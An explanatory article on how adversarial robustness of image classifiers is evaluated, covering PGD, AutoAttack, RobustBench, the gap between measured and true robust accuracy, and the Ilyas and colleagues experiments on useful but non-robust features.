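# Can robustness evaluations of neural networks be trusted? Attack strength, exploitable features and what a failed attack shows

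## What a robustness evaluation measures

A robustness evaluation tests how well a neural network performs on inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. Researchers take a set of test inputs, run a search procedure (an attack) that changes each one within stated limits, and count how often the network still gives the right answer. They developed most of the theory while studying image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. They usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as ship, frog and truck.

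Accuracy on unaltered pictures is a poor guide to accuracy under attack. In their tutorial slides *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. They add a pattern, made faint by multiplying it by 0.005, and the label becomes "airliner" with 99% confidence, though the picture still clearly shows a pig. Such errors are not rare. The public ranking RobustBench includes, for comparison, a CIFAR-10 classifier with no defence. It classifies 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly, but 0.0% once an attacker may shift every colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

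Testing with random noise is much easier than running an attack, but it misses rare failures, which an attack deliberately searches for. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) calculate in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

### How an attack works

A classifier turns the numbers that make up an image into a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is on an image whose correct class is known. The loss is usually cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. It is about 0.09 when p is 91% and about 4.6 when p is 1%.

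The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the loss depends on. Each slope gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that number increases slightly. Training takes the gradient with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to reduce the loss. Mądry and Kolter explain that an attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, take the gradient with respect to the pixels, and adjust the pixels to increase the loss.

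Without limits the exercise would be pointless, since an attacker could simply replace the pig with an airliner. So every evaluation needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, may do and knows. The usual goal is any wrong answer at all (a targeted attack aims at one particular wrong answer). The usual limit on what the attacker may do is a perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon): no colour value may move by more than ε. For CIFAR-10 the customary budget is 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, put the resulting definition in symbols. Let x be an image that the model f correctly puts in class y. Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

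f(x′) ≠ y and d(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where d measures the size of the change, here the largest shift of any colour value. The definition assumes that y is still the right answer for x′. That holds only while ε is small: at a budget of half the full range, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, gradients and any built-in defence. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the outputs, and sometimes cannot do even that. Most evaluations assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues defend this with Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. A model that is robust against an attacker who knows everything is also robust against attackers who know less, but not vice versa.

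The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method. It repeats one update:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y) ) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, y is its right class, and θ stands for the parameters, which stay fixed. L is the loss and ∇ₓL its gradient with respect to the image. The function "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, so every colour value with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount, the step size α. Π is the projection, which returns any value that has left the budget to the nearest allowed one. (The attack climbs, so "descent" is a misnomer that stuck.)

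Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 within a budget of 8. If a colour value starts at 100 and rises at every step, it goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. The attack often begins at a random point inside the budget, and careful evaluators repeat it from several such points (restarts) because a single run may end at a low local maximum of the loss. A related attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), needs less computation because it takes only one step, of size ε.

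The loss in this formula stands in for the attacker's actual goal, which is a wrong answer. Whether an answer is right or wrong provides no gradient to follow, so the attack increases a loss that does. A higher loss usually brings the model closer to a wrong answer but does not guarantee one.

PGD also supplies the best-known defence. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the network as it stands, then updates the parameters on the altered images, and does this over and over. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as a problem with two layers:

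minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum of L(θ, x′, y) over all allowed x′ ]

The attacker seeks the inner maximum and the trainer seeks the outer minimum. Since PGD only approximates the inner maximum, the network learns to resist the examples that PGD finds, and evaluation has to test whether it also resists others. Later attacks broke most rival defences, but adversarial training has held up better. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls it the most widely studied and benchmarked family of defences.

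### Three numbers and how they relate

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy on unaltered images, called clean accuracy, next to a figure for robust accuracy. That second label covers two different quantities. Take N test images xᵢ with right answers yᵢ, and let S(xᵢ) be the set of all versions of xᵢ that the threat model allows, including xᵢ itself. Then

true robust accuracy = (number of i with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ in S(xᵢ)) / N.

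People want to know this quantity, but nobody can measure it directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and a budget of 8 allows each of them up to 17 settings, so one picture has about 17 to the power of 3,072 allowed versions, a number with some 3,780 digits. There are better methods than trying every version, but *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the ranking, notes that exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

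So evaluators compute something else. Write A(xᵢ) for the altered image that attack A returns. Then

measured robust accuracy = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) = yᵢ) / N.

The first formula covers every x′, whereas the second covers only one particular x′, so a model can survive an attack without being robust.

The attack success rate describes the same run from the attacker's side. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count it among the images that the model classified correctly to begin with:

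attack success rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) / (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ).

With this convention, measured robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the success rate. Other researchers divide by the whole dataset, as *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) does, so success rates from two papers may not be comparable unless both use the same denominator.

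Measured robust accuracy can never be lower than true robust accuracy on the same images. If the model is right on every allowed version of an image, it is right on both the unaltered image and the attack's output, since both are allowed versions. Every image that counts towards the true figure therefore also counts towards the measured one. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and Adibi, 2026) states the same bound in terms of attack success, noting that if an attack succeeds on a fraction E of the images, at most a fraction 1 − E can be robust.

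An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a success proves more than a failure. When an attack succeeds, anyone can run the model on the altered image, see the wrong answer and check that the change stayed within the budget. A failure shows only that the attack found no error at the points it visited, and a 20-step PGD run visits about 20 points per start. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed change to a given input alters the model's answer.

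In an ordinary accuracy test, the sample of images may make a classifier look better or worse than it is, and a larger sample shrinks the error in both directions. The error from a weak attack, however, always makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) make this point in terms of loss in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, where the estimate is biased downwards. Testing on ten times as many images would not reduce that bias.

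The measured accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained fell as the attacks got stronger. It classified 87.3% of the unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) attacked the version that the group released as a public challenge, aiming at each wrong class in turn, and reduced its accuracy to 44.03%. RobustBench lists 44.04% under AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed series of four attacks, each of which runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The close agreement between two strong and rather different attacks is decent evidence that a better attack would lower the figure only a little, but both results are upper bounds, and the true figure could be lower.

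### An invented example

Suppose a model correctly classifies 90 of the 100 images in a test set. Adversarial examples exist within the budget for 60 of those 90. The other 30 are robust, so the true robust accuracy is 30%. Two teams that do not know this figure evaluate the model. One runs attack A, which finds adversarial examples for 20 images, and the other runs attack B, which finds them for 50.

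| | Attack A | Attack B | A perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples found | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Robust accuracy reported | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| Attack success rate (out of 90) | 22% | 56% | 67% |
| Truly robust images among the survivors | 30 of 70 | 30 of 40 | 30 of 30 |

Both teams tested the same model on the same images with the same budget, and neither made an arithmetic error. Yet a reader of the first report would think the model more than twice as robust as it is. Uesato and colleagues define a model's obscurity to an attack as the difference between the true risk and the risk that the attack reveals. In this example, it is 40 percentage points for A and 10 for B.

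The bottom row of the table matters most for what follows. When attack A fails on an image that the model classified correctly, the image is robust in 30 cases out of 70, or 43%. When attack B fails, the image is robust in 75% of cases. The same observation, "no adversarial example found", is therefore stronger evidence of robustness in B's report than in A's, because B detects five sixths of the existing adversarial examples and A detects a third. Calculating these shares requires the number of images that have adversarial examples, which is 60 here but unknown in a real evaluation.

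The two teams could pool their results and count an image as broken if either attack broke it. Pooling can only lower the measured figure or leave it unchanged. If all of A's 20 successes are among B's 50, the pooled figure stays at 40%. If A's successes include the 10 images that B missed, the figure drops to the true 30%. A weaker attack can therefore be worth running if it breaks images that the stronger one misses.

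Such revisions happen in practice. On the RobustBench list as of April 2026, one model had the highest robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 75.28%, but ranked second because an attack adapted to its extra component had lowered that figure to 73.10%, below the leader's 73.71%. Another model further down the list had dropped from 18.50% to 7.40%. In July 2026, Bunzel still named the second-ranked model the most robust, at 75.28%, because the comparison ranked models by their AutoAttack scores.

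### From a failed attack to a robust model

People who read a robustness score seldom want to know how one attack fared. They want to know whether the model is robust, and to get from the one to the other they need an argument. Written out for a single image that the model classifies correctly, it runs:

1. The attack failed to find an adversarial example.
2. It would have found one had one existed.
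3. The changes it was allowed to make are those that matter.
4. Therefore the model is robust on this image.

The reasoning is valid. If the attack would have found any adversarial example within the budget and it found none, then none exists there. If the budget also covers the changes that matter, the model withstands those changes. The evaluation shows that the attack failed, but the other two premises are open to doubt, and a robustness score alone supports neither.

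A robustness evaluation assumes that the attack would have found an adversarial example if one existed. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* that an attack can fail either because the model is robust or because the search was too weak, and the score looks the same in both cases. They put the burden of proof on the defender, so a defence should be assumed not to work until someone shows otherwise. Uesato and colleagues ask whether an evaluation would detect adversarial inputs if the model had them. The answer depends on the combination of attack and model. A search that does well on one network may stall on another. It may also be good at exploiting one kind of weakness, such as a pattern that predicts the right class but that a small change can reverse, and poor at exploiting the rest.

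No improvement in the search can support the claim about the allowed changes. A perfect attack with a budget of 8/255 would give the exact robust accuracy for that budget, but no information about rotated pictures. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small pixel changes "necessary but not sufficient". Carlini and colleagues consider the restriction to small changes a highly limited model of real threats, but useful because it is precise. They also expect a model that fails under this restriction to fail under more realistic conditions. Not every attacker has a reason to keep the change small. Someone writing malware can change as much of the program as they like, as long as it still does its damage and the detector classifies it as harmless.

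## Attack strength: how large a change is allowed and how hard the attack searches

Researchers call one attack stronger than another either because it has a larger perturbation budget or because it searches the same budget more thoroughly. The two are easy to confuse because both lower the reported robust accuracy. True robust accuracy at 4/255 and true robust accuracy at 8/255 are different quantities, so a larger budget changes what the evaluation measures. When the budget is fixed, the true robust accuracy stays the same, and a more thorough search brings the measured value closer to it.

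JEM-10, a classifier that Grathwohl and colleagues published in 2020, shows both effects. They reported its robustness at two budgets, and Croce and Hein attacked it again at the same budgets with AutoAttack, their series of four attacks.

| Robust accuracy of JEM-10 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack in the original paper | 72.6% | 47.6% |
| AutoAttack | 47.97% | 9.92% |

The budget doubles from left to right, and the search improves from top to bottom. The model scores almost the same under the original attack at 8/255 as under AutoAttack at 4/255, but the original attack overstates its robustness at 8/255 by at least 37 points.

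### Larger budgets and robustness curves

A robustness curve plots accuracy against the budget ε, starting from clean accuracy at ε = 0. The true curve cannot rise, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one permits. Once the budget covers the whole colour range, an attacker can swap in a picture of something else, so the curve has to reach zero. If a measured curve levels off well above zero, the attack is failing to find changes that would fool the network.

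Two models can seem about equally robust when tested at only one budget, yet have very different accuracies at another. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained small networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothes, and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD from three starting points. One network was adversarially trained with a budget of 0.1 (a tenth of the brightness range) and another with a budget of 0.2. They scored 72.98% and 75.26% when attacked at 0.1, but 8.35% and 68.24% when attacked at 0.2.

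Durgule mainly studied the path that PGD takes and whether the growth of the loss from step to step shows how robust a model is. The two networks had similar average losses at the last step, 0.388 and 0.440, even though their accuracy at 0.2 differed by 60 points. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably distinguish robust models from weaker ones. The comparison is too weak to support this, because the losses come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks are about equally robust. (Durgule also recorded the paths at 0.2 but presents those at 0.1.) Durgule also recommends looking at the step at which a model first fails. But at 0.1 the two networks withstand the attack on about 85% and 89% of the images they classify correctly, so this measure can't separate them by much either. The accuracy figures are the useful part of the study, though they come from one small architecture.

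Scores from different rankings are not comparable for the same reason. RobustBench uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 but 4/255 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Another of its CIFAR-10 lists limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to 0.5, without limiting individual colour values. Bunzel reports an average of 76.36% for the 20 models on that list and 53.44% for the 98 models on the 8/255 list. Bunzel calls the Euclidean limit the weaker threat, so the higher average is not evidence of better defences.

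PGD looks for an error within a fixed budget ε, so each run gives only one point on the curve of accuracy against ε. A minimum-norm attack looks for the smallest change to each image that causes an error. The measured accuracy at any ε is the share of images for which the smallest change it found is larger than ε, so one run gives the whole curve.

### What makes a search thorough

In 2019 Mustafa and colleagues published a defence that constrains a network's internal representations. The network classified 89.16% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and its developers reported 32.32% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 8/255. Croce and Hein later measured 8.16% with AutoPGD, an improved version of PGD, and 0.71% with FAB, a minimum-norm attack. All three attacks used the same network and budget, so the fall of more than 31 points is due to how they searched. Zimmermann and colleagues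 consider both PGD and AutoPGD sub-optimal attacks on this model, and AutoPGD missed some adversarial examples that they had planted in a modified version of it.

Adding more steps to an attack soon stops making it stronger. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with seven different step sizes. With every step size, the loss levelled off below the value AutoPGD reached. They therefore consider the number of steps a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

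Step size matters because long steps cover the allowed region quickly but overshoot the peaks of the loss, while short steps climb the nearest peak and stay there. AutoPGD (APGD) adjusts the step size automatically, so the user chooses only the number of steps. It starts with steps twice the budget, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens them when progress slows. In a 100-step run, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the previous check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if the best loss has not improved since the previous check, unless it shortened the steps at that previous check. After each halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

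Even a fixed method can do well with enough restarts. Qin and colleagues tested their own CIFAR-10 defence with a variant of PGD that took 200 steps from each of 180 starting points, or 36,000 steps per image. They measured 52.81% robust accuracy. The figure under AutoAttack was 52.84%, with at most 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 tries without gradients.

The choice of loss turns out to matter more than the step size. Cross-entropy depends on the probability of the right class, and this probability depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose the three highest scores are 10 for the right class and 7 and 4 for two wrong ones. The right class then has a probability of about 95%. If the network multiplies all its scores by 100, it gives the same answers as before, but the probability becomes 100% to within rounding error. The gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction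 to follow. (This is a simple case of gradient masking, where a model's gradients become useless to an attack although the adversarial examples are still there.)

Croce and Hein's alternative is the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −(z_right − z_wrong) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_right is the score of the right class, z_wrong is the highest score among the wrong classes, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the formula gives −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5, and multiplying every score by 100 does not change this. The value becomes positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

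Croce and Hein measured both improvements on 43 defended models. Under PGD with momentum, its best fixed step size and cross-entropy, average robust accuracy was 54.84%. Replacing the fixed steps with APGD lowered this to 54.00%, while keeping the fixed steps and switching to DLR lowered it to 50.47%. Making both changes lowered it to 48.53%. The differences between attacks were much larger for some models. One CIFAR-10 model, by Atzmon and colleagues, had a clean accuracy of 81.30% and kept 79.67% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.16% when APGD used DLR and aimed at particular wrong classes.

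Targeting specific classes can also make an attack stronger. An untargeted attack moves towards whichever wrong class currently seems closest, but it may never reach that class. Running a targeted attack once for each of several wrong classes keeps the search from getting stuck on a single one. In 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, APGD aimed at nine classes in turn beat untargeted APGD with five random restarts, in one case by more than 12 points.

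### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators would not have to tune any of this for each new defence. It has four components with fixed settings:

1. APGD with cross-entropy, untargeted, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of DLR, for 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack mentioned above. At each step it treats the boundary between the right class and a target class as if it were flat and moves towards it. It also tries nine classes.
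4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that tries random changes, keeps those that help and stops after 5,000 tries. It needs no gradients, so useless gradients do not hinder it.

AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 published models without random components. The exception was the defence that Qin and colleagues had attacked from 180 starting points. Robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 models and more than 30 points lower for eight.

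Most of the components fail badly on some model. APGD with cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues at 89.48% accuracy, while the targeted version broke every image. FAB did not break any images on a model by Xiao and colleagues, but Square Attack reduced that model's accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%. Targeted APGD was the most dependable, never more than 12 points behind the best component. Dropping a component because it did little on other models is therefore risky. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB on the grounds that it posed no threat to the models under test. That may well be true, but FAB was the best single attack on the defence by Mustafa and colleagues.

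AutoAttack is still the standard tool, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but many papers also report PGD, and the two can give very different results. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one training method scores 51.31% under 50 steps of PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. The choice of attack can also change how defences rank. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares several add-ons to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. One of them, CIFS, did better than plain adversarial training under 20 steps of PGD (51.30% against 49.12%) but worse under AutoAttack (43.65% against 44.28%). The paper's own add-on stayed ahead under both attacks, but its lead shrank from 9.5 points under PGD to 3.0 under AutoAttack.

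RobustBench runs AutoAttack on every model it lists and also reports the lowest accuracy that any attack has reached, as "best known robust accuracy". The highest such figure for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, for a 2024 network whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. None of the 98 models that Bunzel counted on the list in July 2026 is newer than 2024.

Later attacks have hardly lowered the scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks. The leader's lowest known score is the same as its AutoAttack score. On the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100, a 2024 attack called MALT lowered the top model's score from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000.

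AutoAttack has been less accurate for models with unusual added components. MeanSparse, a component added to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal signals, raised that same CIFAR-100 network's AutoAttack figure to 44.78%. When evaluators then ran APGD with a substitute gradient for MeanSparse, the figure fell to 42.25%, below the original network's. The CIFAR-10 version lost first place in the same way. AutoAttack's figure can therefore be nearly final for one kind of model and some points too high for another. Croce and Hein themselves recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test.

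### The same attack in different libraries

Evaluators usually take their attacks from public software libraries, and implementations of the same attack can differ greatly in strength. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. To make the comparison fair, they allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting each forward pass (which computes the answer) and each backward pass (which computes the gradient) as one.

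Their optimality score compares an attack with the best result that all the attacks achieved between them. For one network, the calculation goes as follows:

1. For each image, record the smallest change with which the attack caused an error. (Attacks like PGD, which need a fixed budget, run several times while the evaluator doubles or halves ε and then narrows it down.)
2. Draw the attack's robustness curve from these distances.
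3. For each image, take the smallest change that any of the attacks found, and draw a second curve from those. This is the best known curve.
4. Find ε₀, the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, and measure the area under both curves up to that point.
5. Compute the score:

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρ·ε₀ − area under the best known curve)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, so ρ·ε₀ is the area that would remain under the curve if the attack never succeeded. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and ε₀ is 20 steps of colour, which gives an area of 18. If the area under the best known curve is 6 and the area under the attack's curve is 9, the score is (18 − 9)/(18 − 6), or 75%. An attack that finds nothing scores 0%, and one that matches the best known change on every image scores 100%. The final score is the average over the networks for a dataset. The score covers the whole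 curve, so an attack cannot get a high score by doing well at only one budget.

On CIFAR-10, the original version of APGD scored 90.9% and the Art library's version scored 26% when the sum of the changes to all colour values was limited (the ℓ₁ norm). With the usual limit on each single value, they scored 97.5% and 77.5%. Cinà and colleagues repeat the first pair of scores in a short account from 2025 without mentioning the norm, so a reader could easily assume they apply to the usual limit. The scores are also not success rates. With no limit on the size of the change, the original version caused errors on 100% of the images and the Art version on 98.8%, but the Art version needed larger changes.

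The cause was the default number of restarts. Art's version restarts five times and the original runs once, so Art's version used up its 2,000 passes before it had tried the smaller budgets. More restarts normally make a search more thorough, but under a fixed limit they leave fewer passes for the rest of the search. Art's version might have done much better without the limit, so the 26% reflects its default settings under that limit, not the algorithm itself.

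An attack's original code can perform worse than a reimplementation. On ImageNet, with the usual kind of limit, the original APGD scored 39.1% and the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The original used cross-entropy by default, while AdvLib used DLR. Cinà and colleagues also found programming errors, such as an attack that crashes if its starting point fails for one image in the batch. A paper that says only "we used APGD" therefore omits the implementation and the loss, which can matter as much as the choice of attack.

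No attack reached 100%, which means that for each of them some other attack found a smaller change on at least some images.

### When strong attacks agree

AttackBench builds its best known curve from the results of 102 attack implementations. If all of them missed the same adversarial examples, an attack could miss those examples too and still score 100%. The same doubt applies to any model that has been tested with several strong attacks. If the attacks all give the same figure for its robustness, there may be no more adversarial examples to find, or the attacks may all be missing the same ones.

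*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes a simple check based on the idea that a truly robust model should not lose much accuracy when the attack gets stronger. The reasoning is right, but a model that is not robust can also pass if the second attack is no better suited to it than the first. This happened in Croce and Hein's results with a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and Zhang. Its developers reported 66.9% robust accuracy at 8/255. APGD with cross-entropy gave 69.62%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, gave 66.77%, so all three results agreed to within three points. But targeted APGD gave 29.73%, FAB gave 29.10%, and all four attacks together gave 26.93%. Square Attack also seemed to confirm the result for Mustafa and colleagues' defence, giving 33.91% against the original 32.32%. The four attacks together reduced that defence's accuracy to 0.28%.

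By contrast, three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same accuracy on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues: 44.75% for APGD with cross-entropy, 44.28% for targeted APGD and 44.75% for FAB. Square Attack gave 53.10%, but a black-box attack with 5,000 tries should do worse than attacks that can use good gradients. On Wang and Zhang's network, Square Attack did better than APGD with cross-entropy, which was a reason to distrust the gradients there.

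It also matters whether the attacks break the same images. On Mądry and colleagues' network, targeted APGD left 4,428 of the 10,000 test images unbroken, and AutoAttack's other three components together broke only 24 of those. On Mustafa and colleagues' network, FAB left 71, and the others broke 43 of them. If a new kind of attack breaks many of the images that earlier attacks left, the next one probably will too, but there is less reason to expect a large fall in measured robustness if several different attacks leave nearly the same images unbroken. This depends on the attacks differing in ways that matter for the network being tested. AutoAttack's components differ in loss, goal and use of gradients, but they still overestimated the robustness of networks with MeanSparse because none of them was built to deal with it.

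In a few cases, a proof limits how much further a stronger attack could lower the measured robustness. For the most robust network that Croce and Hein tested on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a proof shows that at least 93.32% of the test images withstand every change within the budget of 0.3. Its developers had measured 96.38% with their own attack, and AutoAttack lowered that to 93.96%. The true figure therefore lies between 93.32% and 93.96%, so no future attack within this budget can lower AutoAttack's result by more than 0.64 points.

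## What attacks exploit: predictive features of the data and flaws of the trained network

Attacks differ in the kinds of weakness they tend to find in a network. To judge what a failed attack shows, an evaluator therefore needs some idea of why small changes fool networks. Many researchers used to regard adversarial examples as flaws caused by the thousands of dimensions of an image or by overfitting, where a network learns chance patterns in its training images that do not recur in new ones. If that were the whole explanation, better training might remove adversarial examples.

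Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a different explanation for adversarial examples in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Ordinary training favours any pattern that predicts the right class, including patterns too faint for people to see. A small change to an image can reverse some of these faint patterns, so that the altered image contains real evidence for the wrong class. The network then uses that evidence as it was trained to.

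### Features that predict the class but do not survive an attack

The definitions are simplest with two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is any function f that turns an image into a number, for example a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale each feature so that its average over all images is 0 and its variance is 1. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

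average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the worst allowed change δ to each image:

average of [ the minimum of y · f(x + δ) over all allowed δ ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero, but under attack its average falls below zero, so on average it points to the wrong class. Whether a feature is robust depends on the threat model, since a feature that is robust to perturbations of up to 2/255 may not be robust to perturbations of up to 8/255.

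An invented example shows how a feature can be both highly predictive and easy to reverse. Suppose each input consists of 10,000 numerical signals, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single signal matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 signals keeps the mean at 0.03 times the label but divides the standard deviation of the noise by 100 (the square root of 10,000), to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time.

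Now suppose an attacker shifts every signal by 0.06 against the label. This shift is 6% of a signal's standard deviation, far too small to notice in any one signal. But it moves the mean of the average from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, so the sign of the average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. A single strong signal with a mean of 3 times the label and a standard deviation of 1 is just as accurate before the attack, and the same shift lowers its accuracy by only about 0.03 percentage points.

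Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula for features that are weighted sums of the input values. When the budget limits each value separately, it reads:

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · (sum of the absolute weights) / (standard deviation of the weighted sum)

In the example, the weights add up to 1. Over both classes, the average has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.03²), or about 0.032, so the feature's usefulness is 0.03/0.032, or about 0.95. A budget of 0.06 lowers the usefulness by about 1.90, to −0.95. A budget of 0.03 would be enough to reduce it to zero.

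Goh also looked for useful, non-robust features in the CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. These pictures vary along many separate directions. The fine-grained directions were less useful and less robust than the others, and no single direction was both very useful and non-robust. But when Goh added up all the directions below a certain level of robustness, the sum was useful and non-robust, much like the average of the 10,000 signals.

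Goh found a second way to build a useful, non-robust feature, which is to combine a robust, useful feature with a non-robust, useless one. The combination meets the definition even though all of its predictive power comes from the robust part. Because the definition has this weakness, experiments are needed to show that networks rely on predictive patterns that are themselves fragile.

### Training on filtered images

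Nobody can list all the features of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks as filters. To build what they call the robust dataset, they proceeded as follows:

1. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, limiting the Euclidean length of each change to 0.5.
2. They took a training image, say of a ship, and recorded the numbers in the network's last layer before the class scores. These numbers are the features that the network uses to choose a class.
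3. They started from a different training image, picked at random, and altered it over 1,000 gradient steps until it produced nearly the same numbers as the ship.
4. They labelled the result "ship".

The starting image also brings in features, but these do not predict the label because the image was chosen independently of it. Ilyas and colleagues also built a "non-robust dataset" in the same way from an ordinary network. Its images still look mostly like their starting images, so most of its labels seem wrong. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each dataset without using attacks and tested them on the original test images.

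| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust dataset, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Non-robust dataset, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust dataset withstood far more attacks than the network trained on the original images, even though its training included no attacks. The training method was the same, so the difference must come from the data. To check that a weak attack was not responsible, Ilyas and colleagues ran up to 2,500 steps of PGD and tried a second loss. The accuracy at a budget of 0.25 levelled off at about 48%.

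The protection does not extend to larger changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with a limit on how much each colour value could change. Their network scored 42.2% at a limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network scored 61.6%. They suspected that non-robust features had come back, and checked by using the new network as the filter for another set of images. The resulting images looked like those an ordinary network produces. Their explanation is that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, so ordinary training on a "robust" dataset can still learn the non-robust ones.

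### Training on wrong labels

In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built two training sets that look to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. For each training image, they chose a target class and ran 100 steps of PGD on an ordinary network to make it put the image in that class, keeping the Euclidean length of the change within 0.5. They then labeled the altered image with the target class. The target was random in one set. In the other, it was always the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every bird "cat".

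The version with shifted labels is the harder test. Every picture labelled "frog" shows a dog, plus a faint pattern that shifts the attacked network's prediction towards "frog". A new network could fit these training images by learning what dogs look like and labelling them frogs, but it would then get almost every original test image wrong. The new network can recognise real frogs only if it learns the faint pattern and real frogs have that pattern too.

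| Clean accuracy after training on | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Nine-class ImageNet subset, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Altered images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

Guessing would score about 10%. The networks also scored 55% after training on random labels and 44% after training on shifted ones when tested on separate photographs that other researchers later collected to match CIFAR-10, so the patterns are not specific to one test set.

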